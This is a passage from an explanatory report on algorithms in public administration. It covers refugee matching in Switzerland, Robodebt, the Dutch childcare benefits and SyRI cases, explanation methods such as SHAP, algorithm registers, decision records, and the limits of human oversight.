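Novissi's model predicts who is poor, not what the money will do for them. That is reasonable for emergency cash, because $20 usually matters more to a poorer household. With many other services, the people in most trouble aren't the ones whom the service helps most. Suppose an employment office has one place left on a training course:

| Jobseeker | Chance of a job without the course | Chance with the course | Benefit |
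|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| B | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| C | 90% | 91% | 1 point |

When an employment office uses a model that predicts unemployment to fill a place on a course, the place goes to person A, who is most at risk, even if the course would help person B ten times as much. The office may still prefer A, on the grounds that people with the worst prospects have the strongest claim, but it should know how much benefit it gives up by not choosing B.

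Benefit is also harder to predict, because past records show whether each person found work after taking or skipping the course, but not what would have happened if they had done the opposite. If caseworkers sent their most motivated clients on the course, the records will make it look more effective than it is. A randomised trial avoids this bias by assigning people to the course at random.

### Placing refugees where they may find work

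Switzerland distributes refugees among its 26 cantons, roughly in proportion to population. A program called GeoMatch predicts how much each refugee would work in every canton, so it compares the options that officials actually have. An optimiser then recommends a canton for each case. Suppose two cantons have one place each, and the predicted chances of employment are:

| | Canton X | Canton Y |
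|---|---|---|
| Refugee A | 30% | 20% |
| Refugee B | 28% | 10% |

If refugee A is sent to canton X and refugee B to canton Y, the expected number of jobs between them is 0.40. Swapping them raises it to 0.48 and uses the same number of places in each canton. But the swap lowers A's chance of a job from 30% to 20% in order to raise B's from 10% to 28%. Swiss officials don't take refugees' own preferences into account, except in narrow cases such as close family ties.

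Until 2026, the published evidence for such programs came from backtests, in which researchers apply a program to past arrivals and estimate what would have happened. The original Swiss backtest predicted that third-year employment would rise from 15% to 26%.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains a reason to distrust the predicted gains from such decisions, using refugee matching as a case study. Suppose a refugee has a 20% chance of a job in every Swiss canton, but each of the 26 predictions has a typical error of five percentage points. The highest prediction will be about 30% by chance. An optimiser will pick that canton, and a researcher who believes the prediction will expect a gain of ten percentage points, although the real gain is zero.

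A trial can test whether algorithmic matching helps refugees find work because it counts real jobs. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,000 Swiss cases, each a single refugee or a family, placed between January 2020 and June 2023. The migration authority's software randomly gave each case either the GeoMatch algorithm's recommendation or a canton drawn at random under the same quotas. The placement officers didn't know which they were seeing.

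Adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 4.3 points. The gap widened over time, reaching 4.6 points in the 36th month, when 44.8% of adults in the comparison group had a job. That gain was a little under half of what the backtest had predicted.

Bansak and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the conditions of the trial. The authority required each nationality to be spread evenly, so GeoMatch couldn't send more French speakers to French-speaking cantons if that upset the quotas. It also had no data on education or previous work. The pandemic changed the job market just after the trial began, so the first predictions were based on outdated conditions. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the gain in months worked was 3.9 points, compared with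 the 3.0 the model predicted. That is a good sign, but the researchers hadn't planned to split the results this way, and the true gain could be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.7 points.

The same team built and evaluated GeoMatch, but random assignment and the use of the government's own employment records left little room for bias in the team's favor. The researchers assume that running the program costs 50 Swiss francs per adult and estimate that the government gains about 1,300 francs net over three years, excluding the cost of developing the software.

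The officers could override any recommendation, but they followed about 97% of them, and just as often when the canton had been chosen at random. Their approval therefore did not indicate that a refugee was likely to find work in that canton.

### Robodebt's averaging error

The Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme compared yearly incomes in tax records with the fortnightly incomes people had reported while claiming. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that finished in 2023, traced the scheme to a proposal from the Department of Human Services. The social services minister put the proposal forward in 2015 as a budget measure to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11.

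The tax records contained a total for the year, but entitlement to benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The scheme bridged the gap by averaging. Take someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for the other half while correctly reporting no income:

average = (13 × $2,000 + 13 × $0) / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

To the software, this person appears to have earned $1,000 a fortnight throughout, including the months on benefits. Suppose the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The claimant was entitled to the full $550. On the averaged income, the entitlement would be:

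$550 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $100

The difference is $450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, a person who owes nothing acquires a debt of $5,850.

Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. If someone on benefits all year earned $2,600 in one fortnight and hid it, the average would be $100 a fortnight. Under the same rules, the software would find no debt, although the claimant should have received nothing for that fortnight.

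Income averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have them. Averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford thought "they can't possibly have done that" when he noticed the problem in 2017.

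Before Robodebt, staff had looked into such discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. Under the new scheme, the department passed that work to claimants. It sent them a letter asking them to explain the difference, sometimes years after the job had ended. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips, the department could calculate a debt from their averaged income. This saved a great deal of staff time, which was part of the scheme's appeal, and let the department pursue far more people.

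The Robodebt software applied a fixed rule, not a trained model, and an auditor could have reproduced any of the debts with a calculator. The scheme went ahead even though government lawyers had warned beforehand that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, it ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In the preface to the report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method had got into a government scheme, and was startled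 by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a trained model helped to decide which recipients of childcare benefit to investigate, and officials then demanded the money back. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that scored applications for the benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model was self-learning, meaning it could change how it worked as new examples came in, without a programmer writing the changes.

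One input to the Dutch tax office's algorithm was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that people of other nationalities received higher risk scores as a result. Removing that input might not have prevented this, because other data, such as a postcode, can be a proxy for nationality.

A model trained on inspection results can also reinforce its own errors. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 10% of the applications in each group contain a mistake. Inspectors check 300 applications from the first group and find 30 with mistakes, then check 100 from the second and find 10. If the model treats every unchecked application as correct, the first group looks three times as error-prone. It therefore receives higher risk scores, and inspectors check even more of its applications the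 next year. Checking some applications from each group at random would reveal that their error rates are the same.

The repayment rule made the model's selections so destructive. The tax authority took the law to mean that parents who couldn't account for part of their childcare costs had no right to any of the benefit. Suppose a family received €9,000 towards costs of €10,000 and had receipts for only €9,800. Under this all-or-nothing rule, the family owed the full €9,000, rather than the €180 it would have owed under a proportional rule.

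According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most had low incomes, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The algorithm was only partly to blame for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes the case of Chermaine Leysner, who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay childcare benefits going back to 2008. The tax authority didn't adopt the risk model until 2013, so her case must have started another way. Officials also investigated whole groups of families because they used the same childcare agency. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but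 a family could still have lost everything over a missing receipt.

### Language models in ministries

Governments have only recently begun to use language models on the rules themselves, and most of the published figures measure speed. The British tool, Consult, has the narrowest task. When a department asks the public about a proposed rule, thousands of people may reply in their own words. Consult suggests themes, officials correct them, and the model assigns each reply to one or more. Officials check the results and write the summary, and ministers decide what to do.

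The British government first tested Consult in 2025 on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that its results were close to those of officials. For more than 50,000 replies about the water industry, it reported that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Such savings are plausible because sorting replies by hand is slow and repetitive. But the usual scores depend mainly on how well a tool identifies common themes. If three replies out of 2,000 point out that a proposal is unlawful, the tool could misplace all three and its score would hardly change.

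The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by President Trump, had built an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and recommend abolishing those that no law requires. DOGE staff expected that about half could be abolished. At the housing department, the tool reviewed more than 1,000 regulatory sections in under two weeks, but employees told the newspaper that it had sometimes misread the law.

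Under the plan, agency staff would review the tool's choices. American law also generally requires an agency to publish a proposed repeal and consider public comments, and courts can overturn a repeal that the agency can't justify. But the volume would make mistakes hard to catch. If the tool marked 100,000 rules for removal and were right about 95% of them, lawyers would have to find the 5,000 mistakes. The number of sections processed doesn't measure how many of those mistakes they would catch.

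The United Arab Emirates has the broadest plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to link the country's laws to court rulings, government procedures and public services, track their effects, and suggest amendments. Before the system existed, officials forecast that it would cut the time needed to make new laws by up to 70%. This forecast concerned the speed of lawmaking, not how well the laws would work. The cabinet and the country's rulers keep the formal power to approve federal laws.

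### Albania's virtual minister

Albania attracted the most attention by giving software a place in its government. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the state's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister that would make public tenders, the competitions for government contracts, "100% incorruptible". Albania has a long history of rigged tenders.

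Diella is not legally a minister, because the constitution allows only a human being to hold the office, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The Albanian Government's cabinet list makes Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real part in decisions. The government had released no details of Diella's training data, code or who supervised it.

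Software can remove some opportunities for bribery, for example by rejecting every bid that arrives after the deadline, but the people who write the specifications or run the system can still influence the outcome. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) reported that prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director of the agency that developed Diella. The prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. The investigation was still under way, and the contract for Diella was not among the suspect ones.

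By the time Rama presented a new purchasing system in 2026, the promise had changed. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the event, Diella is to gather information about bidders from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect the documents themselves, and to oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Humans are to keep making the decisions. Rama said that the government was ready to start building the system, so there were no results to measure yet. An undated notice from the agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the autumn of the following year as the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement.

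According to Rama, procedures without open competition fell from 31% of Albanian tenders in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent full year, and 23% of contracts in 2025 attracted only one bid. The fall began more than a decade before Diella existed, so it can't be attributed to the system, but the figures would still make a useful baseline. If Diella works as Rama hopes, the share of contracts with a single bidder should fall below 23%, and firms that used to win every tender should start to lose some.

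### Why mistakes last longer in government

A family on benefits can't switch to another benefits office, whereas a shop's customer can go elsewhere and a trader can stay out of a market that looks unsafe. Swiss law restricts refugees from changing canton, and only about 5% of the cases in GeoMatch's comparison group had anyone living outside the original canton within three years. People in this position have to live with a wrong decision while they try to get it corrected, and the organisation has less reason to hurry because it won't lose them as customers.

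Problems also take longer to become clear in government programs than in power grids or trading. A grid's frequency shows within seconds that generation is too low, and Knight Capital's error was unmistakable within an hour. Robodebt, by contrast, ran for more than four years. GeoMatch's developers had to wait three years to learn whether a placement had worked, so they couldn't use the results of placements made early on to improve those made later in the pandemic.

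Worse, the feedback in a control loop can record errors as progress. Robodebt was meant to recover money, and when a claimant gave up and paid a false debt, the payment counted as money recovered. Complaints and appeals were better evidence of errors, but officials had to be willing to treat them as evidence about the method and not just about one claimant.

The goals of public programmes are more open to dispute than a power grid's target frequency of 60 hertz, and an algorithm needs one of them written as a number. Switzerland's migration authority chose the share of months in work, which counts a month of washing dishes the same as a month of nursing and gives no credit for time spent training as a nurse. Togo chose to pay the poorest. Aiken and colleagues point out that after a disaster, a government might prefer to find the people whose consumption had fallen furthest. These may be different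 people, since a shopkeeper who lost everything in a flood would rank near the top by lost consumption but might not be among the poorest.

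## Why the decisions are hard to see and to contest

A person who wants to challenge a decision first has to find out how the organisation reached it. Often they can't, and sometimes the organisation's own staff and auditors can't either. This condition, called opacity, has four main causes:

- Secrecy: the organisation knows how its system works but won't tell. The Dutch government refused to show its model for finding benefit fraud even to the judges reviewing it, according to the judgment of The Hague District Court (2020).
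- Missing records: nobody kept the information. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, cites an expert who said in October that few utilities could work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done with it and for what reason. That is one person's impression, not a survey.
- Complexity: staff have the program and its records but can't follow them. The Dutch markets regulator warned that trading firms might be unable to explain what their own algorithms do.
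- Interaction: each organisation can explain its own part, but no single log covers the whole. The flash crash of May 2010 involved many firms and two kinds of market, and regulators didn't publish their account until September.

A court order can end secrecy, but it won't simplify a complex model or bring back a record that nobody kept.

### What an explanation method delivers

The usual response to complexity is feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, adds the inputs one at a time in different orders and averages how much each one changes the output. For a model that simply adds up weighted inputs, Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, gives the result as:

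contribution = weight × (this person's value − average value)

Suppose a benefits office gives each claim a risk score and investigates those that score 30 or more. The score depends on how many forms the claimant sent late, how many months they have been out of work and how many months they have received benefits. The average claimant has sent 1 form late, been out of work for 6 months and received benefits for 6 months. One claimant has sent 2 forms late, been out of work for 12 months and received benefits for 12 months.

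Most people claim as soon as they lose a job, so the two durations are nearly always equal in the office's data. Three models then fit the data equally well:

- Model A: 5 × late forms + 2 × months out of work
- Model B: 5 × late forms + 2 × months on benefits
- Model C: 5 × late forms + months out of work + months on benefits

All three give this claimant 34 points and the average claimant 17. They explain the difference of 17 points in three ways:

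| Model | Late forms | Months out of work | Months on benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Each explanation is correct for its own model, but the difference matters if the claimant appeals. Suppose the office's records are wrong, and the claimant has been out of work for only 6 months, after receiving benefits alongside a part-time job. Correcting the error lowers model A's score to 22, and the investigation stops. Model B's score stays at 34, so the investigation continues. The outcome of the appeal depends on which model the office chose, and the office may not know it made that choice.

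Some explanations are more robust. With one fewer late form, the claimant would have scored 29 points under all three models, so the office could safely tell them that this would have prevented the investigation.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs carry overlapping information, no ranking of their importance can at once reflect the model accurately, stay the same when engineers retrain it, and put every input in order. In their example, a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Across 20 rounds of training that differ only in their random starting point, income can come out as the main factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

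The proposed remedy is to average the explanations of at least 25 models. This reduces reversals to below 1%, but it ranks inputs as tied when it can't separate them. Averaging the explanations of models A and B, for example, gives each duration 6 points. But unless the office also uses the average of the models' scores, the averaged explanation describes a group of models rather than the one that picked the claimant.

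Different kinds of models disagree too. Thackshanaramana compared models on 24 datasets, using only cases where they made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, their rankings of the inputs differed substantially. More data won't necessarily help, because a model that adds up its inputs can't represent the effect of two inputs that matter only in combination, but one built from decision trees can.

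Even a stable attribution shows only which inputs changed the score. A claimant can learn that a postcode added 8 points and still not know whether the office had a good reason to count it.

### What an optimiser can show

An optimiser's output is more useful for answering the question "why not something else?" In the earlier two-plant example, the cheap plant at A produced 100 MW and the expensive one at B produced 50 MW. The solver's output also includes a price for each constraint, the amount by which the total cost would fall if that limit were one unit looser. The limit on the line from A to B has a price of $30, and the plants' limits have a price of zero. So the line's limit is the binding constraint, which stops the plant at A from producing more.

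Anyone can check that raising the line limit from 100 MW to 101 MW would let A produce 101 MW and B 49 MW, cutting the cost from $4,500 to $4,470. A surrogate model might give the same original schedule of 100 MW from A and 50 MW from B, but its output would include no reason for it unless its designers also trained it to predict the prices.

The prices can also be ambiguous. If the plant at A could produce only 100 MW, the same as the line's limit, any split of the $30 between the two limits would satisfy the equations, much as the three models split the 12 points. On a real AC grid, where the problem isn't convex, the prices apply only to small changes around the solver's answer. They are also calculated for a fixed objective, so a resident who thinks the grid should cut pollution before cost can't use them to challenge that objective.

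### Models that people can read

Another option is to use a model that people can follow without a separate explanation, such as a short list of rules or a points system. Because the model is its own explanation, the explanation can't be inaccurate. Staff can also spot a foolish rule before it affects anyone. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a long dispute between those who argue that complex "black box" models are more accurate and those who argue that the difference is rarely large.

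Recent tests differ on whether black boxes are more accurate than readable models, depending on the data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The black box ranked a positive case above a negative one 91.7% of the time, and the readable model did so 90.0% of the time. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an average gap of at most 0.12 percentage points between its models and a similar black box across 55 datasets. Those models show how much weight each past case received, but a neural network still determines which cases count as similar.

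The gap between readable models and black boxes can also be large. In *XNNTab* (2025), which scores models from 0 to 1, a simple weighted-sum model scored 0.782 on one dataset, close to the best black box at 0.815. On another, it scored 0.358 while the best black box scored 0.974. A decision tree scored 0.932 on the second dataset, so much of the loss came from choosing the wrong kind of readable model. However, a tree with thousands of branches is hardly readable.

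The comparison of black boxes with curves concludes that an accurate black box plus explanations works well, because the explanations reproduce most of its predictions. This is less reassuring to a claimant whose explanation would change if the office retrained the model. Explanation software can also contain errors. While developing their test, the researchers found that one natural way of reading a popular tool's output reversed every explanation.

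For decisions about individuals, it makes sense to try a readable model first and replace it only if there is evidence of a worthwhile gain, although a readable model doesn't help people who never see it.

### New York's missing list

Auditors can't examine a system they don't know exists. In April 2025 New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that the state had no inventory of the AI it was using. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* describes the audit, which covered four agencies from 2019 to late 2024. None had regularly checked whether its AI was accurate and unbiased. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from the state's AI policy, although the state's technology office had determined that the policy applied.

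The state published its first inventory that December. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that the inventory listed 19 programs from 13 of roughly 100 agencies. It included neither the facial recognition software, in use since 2010, nor anything from the State Police. Agencies could ask to withhold entries for privacy or safety reasons, so some of the gaps may be deliberate. The technology office hadn't independently validated the entries, and its director acknowledged that the total seemed low.

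DiNapoli's August 2026 report on New York City, a follow-up to a 2023 audit, found a similar problem. The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, relied on agencies to report their own, and had no formal process for complaints about AI, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That is progress, but the list could still omit a system that a claimant needs to know about.

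### The Dutch fraud model that judges couldn't see

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. It combined records from several public bodies, covering 17 categories of data. A risk model gave points for each suspicious sign, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total reached a cut-off. One sign was a pair of benefit recipients registered at different addresses who seemed to live together. After further analysis, the labour inspectorate could file a risk report on a person. The law didn't require anyone to tell that person about the report, which officials could keep for two years.

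Civil society groups sued. The government told the court that SyRI was only a "simple decision tree", but refused to disclose the model or its indicators because people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. That is a reason not to publish a cut-off, but a much weaker reason to withhold the model from judges, who could have examined it in private.

The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and assumed, without being able to check, that SyRI wasn't then using deep learning. But they found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report, and they couldn't rule out discrimination, especially as the government had used SyRI only in "problem" districts. In 2020 the court struck down the legislation for violating the right to private life, because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. It did not find that the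 model was inaccurate or biased.

### The right to an explanation

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, bans fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, with some exceptions. Where an exception applies, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU's highest court have made this right more useful.

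The first ruling, in the 2023 SCHUFA case, closed a loophole. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision, while the bank could say that it didn't know how the agency calculated it. The court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

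The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling, which requires the company to explain which personal data it used, and how, clearly enough for the customer to understand and challenge the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, and according to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets* (2025), neither is a detailed description of every step.

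The court suggested telling the customer how different data would have changed the result. In the benefits example, that could mean telling the claimant how one fewer late form would have changed the decision. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. This procedure would also have suited SyRI.

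These rights protect only people whose personal data a system uses, so they don't help a town that loses power because of a bad dispatch. They also work one request at a time, and a faulty rule like Robodebt's may become obvious only when someone compares many cases. According to Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler*, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to let organisations refuse or charge for requests if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. Depending on how courts interpret it, this change could make the right harder to use for people who mainly want to fight a decision.

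### Public registers

An algorithm register lets people find a system before it harms them. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites a count of 69 active registers worldwide by 2024. The Netherlands launched its national register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. Nearly two years later, the Dutch audit office found that only 5% of the government AI systems it had counted were listed, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported.

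Coverage has improved since then. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 descriptions in June 2026, about 40% more than 11 months earlier. Nobody knows how many algorithms the government uses, so the share registered is unknown. Entries can also lack detail. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority found that only 5% of the registered algorithms had an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights, and that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve*, 2025). The authority wants registration made compulsory.

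Mandatory disclosure helps, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of their AI use, and *Designing transparency for government AI* counts 125 so far. US federal agencies must also publish AI inventories, but federal auditors found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories they reviewed, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026).

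The EU's AI Act also provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, but police, migration and border systems go in a section that the public can't see. The Dutch authority points out that simple decision rules may not count as AI at all. So a scheme like Robodebt could stay out of the database.

### What a decision record should contain

A register describes a system in general. To contest one decision, a person needs a record of that decision, made at the time. It should contain at least five things, shown here for the benefits claim and the two-plant grid:

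| Item | Benefits claim | Grid dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2 late forms, 12 months out of work and 12 on benefits, with the source of each figure | Demand of 150 MW, a line limit of 100 MW, both plants' prices |
| Version | Model A, with a cut-off of 30 | The solver, its settings and the grid map in use |
| Objective | Find claims that contain mistakes | Meet demand at the lowest cost |
| Alternatives considered | No action, or a phone call to the claimant | All 150 MW from B, rejected because it costs $3,000 an hour more |
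| Approval | The caseworker's name, what they saw and when | The operator's name, or a note that the software acted alone |

Earlier failures show why these details matter. Robodebt's inputs did not show that a fortnightly income was really an average of yearly income. At Knight Capital, one of eight servers was running old code, and a record of which version handled each order would have identified that server.

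An auditor can test a record by running the saved version of the system on the saved inputs. If the result doesn't match the original decision, something is missing. Language-model agents may fail this test even with good records, because identical runs can produce different answers, as they did in the beer game. An agent's record therefore has to include everything it read, every tool it used and what each tool returned. The agent's explanation of its reasons can't replace this record, because it may be wrong.

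Not everyone needs full access. A claimant could see their own record, while an auditor or judge could also examine the model and compare thousands of cases.

In markets, investigators also have to combine the records of many firms, which requires shared order numbers and clocks that agree very closely. Trading races can be over in millionths of a second, so if two firms' clocks differ by a thousandth of a second, investigators can't tell from the logs which firm moved first.

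## Whether people can still overrule the system

A good decision record helps someone overturn a decision afterwards. Overruling a system while it is running takes more. The person in charge needs time to act, information about what is happening, the skill to judge it, the authority to intervene, and a working alternative if they switch the system off. How hard these are to provide depends partly on how fast the system runs:

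| Need | Power grid | Stock market | Public office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds for frequency, minutes for an overloaded line | Too little to check any single order | Weeks, though a caseworker may have only minutes per case |
| Information | Thousands of sensors, read through software that can fail | The firm's own orders and holdings, but not other firms' plans | Files that may be wrong or incomplete |
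| Skill | Running the grid by hand, which operators rarely do | Recognising a faulty program from its trades | Knowing the law and the claimant's circumstances |
| Authority | Operators can disconnect equipment | Staff can halt the firm's programs | Caseworkers may need a supervisor's consent |
| Working alternative | Manual dispatch, which is too slow for balancing | Stop trading, but keep the risk on existing holdings | Decisions by staff, if the office still has enough of them |

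Oversight can fail even when operators have the training and authority to act, if they lack accurate information. On 14 August 2003, conventional (non-AI) alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without alerting the operators. Lines failed, but for more than an hour the operators didn't realise how serious the situation was. Neighbouring companies phoned to report trouble, but the operators trusted their screens more. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

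Public offices have less time to review decisions in practice than they do in theory. A caseworker who has to approve 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, the caseworker can check 16 and has to approve the other 44 unread.

### How often reviewers disagree

In 2014 Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based on a computerised interview. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people with the third profile got very little. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases, partly because they lacked time and feared having to justify the change to a supervisor. If the program chose the wrong profile 5% of the time, clerks would have corrected fewer than one error in eight,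 even if every change they made was right. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against the system's legal basis.

An accurate system needs few corrections, so a low rate of overrides doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Giving reviewers recommendations of known quality reveals more. The Swiss refugee trial did this, and officers accepted randomly chosen cantons as readily as the algorithm's choices. But a random canton isn't always a bad one, and the officers had little information to help them tell the difference.

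The experimental evidence for automation bias is more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to make staffing decisions about schoolteachers, using advice that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants were told the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whoever gave it. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them wary.

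These results are evidence against the idea that people defer to machines more than to human experts, but people can rely too heavily on experts too. A short experiment also can't reproduce a working day in which the software has been right 99 times before the hundredth case.

In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair program or a discriminatory one. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one.

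Overriding a program can also make things worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they have information the program lacks.

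The way software presents its advice may help too. GridOptions, the Dutch advisory tool, shows operators evidence for and against several plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say this reduces both excessive trust and distrust. An operator who sees only one recommendation can accept or reject it, but has little to compare it with.

### The case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, examined 41 policies on government algorithms and argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Many policies let an agency use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it, but the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what those policies expect of them. Green concluded that the rules give false reassurance, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and to blame the caseworker overseeing it when it fails.

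Before using an algorithm, agencies would be required under Green's proposal to justify it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Under this rule, the Polish government would have had to test whether clerks could spot a wrong profile before it relied on them to do so.

People do catch some errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault sometimes miscalculated the risk score that staff used when screening reports of child neglect. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff could compare the score with the phone call and the family's records, while the officers in the Swiss trial had much less information to compare.

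Defenders of oversight rules also say that an imperfect check is better than none, and that naming a person gives claimants someone to appeal to. Both points are reasonable, but they don't answer Green's complaint that agencies use the check to justify systems they would otherwise have to reject. The Allegheny result also fits his proposal, since it is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce.

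### Losing the skill to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central problem in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then expect those people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operators get less practice but have to handle the unusual situations. Even a motivated person also can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens.

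More reliable software gives operators less practice at taking over. If a grid controller fails once every two years and a quarter of the operators are on shift at a time, each operator faces one failure every eight years on average. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant bring skills they learned under manual control, which their successors never acquire.

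A 2025 study measured something similar in medicine. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

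AI can also hinder people from learning a skill. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a randomised trial in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without AI. Comparable measurements for grid operators, traders and caseworkers are hard to find, although many of their tasks also depend on practice.

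### Depending on a supplier

An organisation that keeps its skilled staff can still lose control to a supplier if it cannot inspect, correct or quickly replace the supplier's software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The cause was an ordinary software error, but an update to a widely used AI model could reach as many organisations just as quickly.

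Outside suppliers provide more than half of the AI systems that British financial firms consider highly material. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology that supports critical functions. An exit plan is much less useful if the alternative supplier runs the same underlying model.

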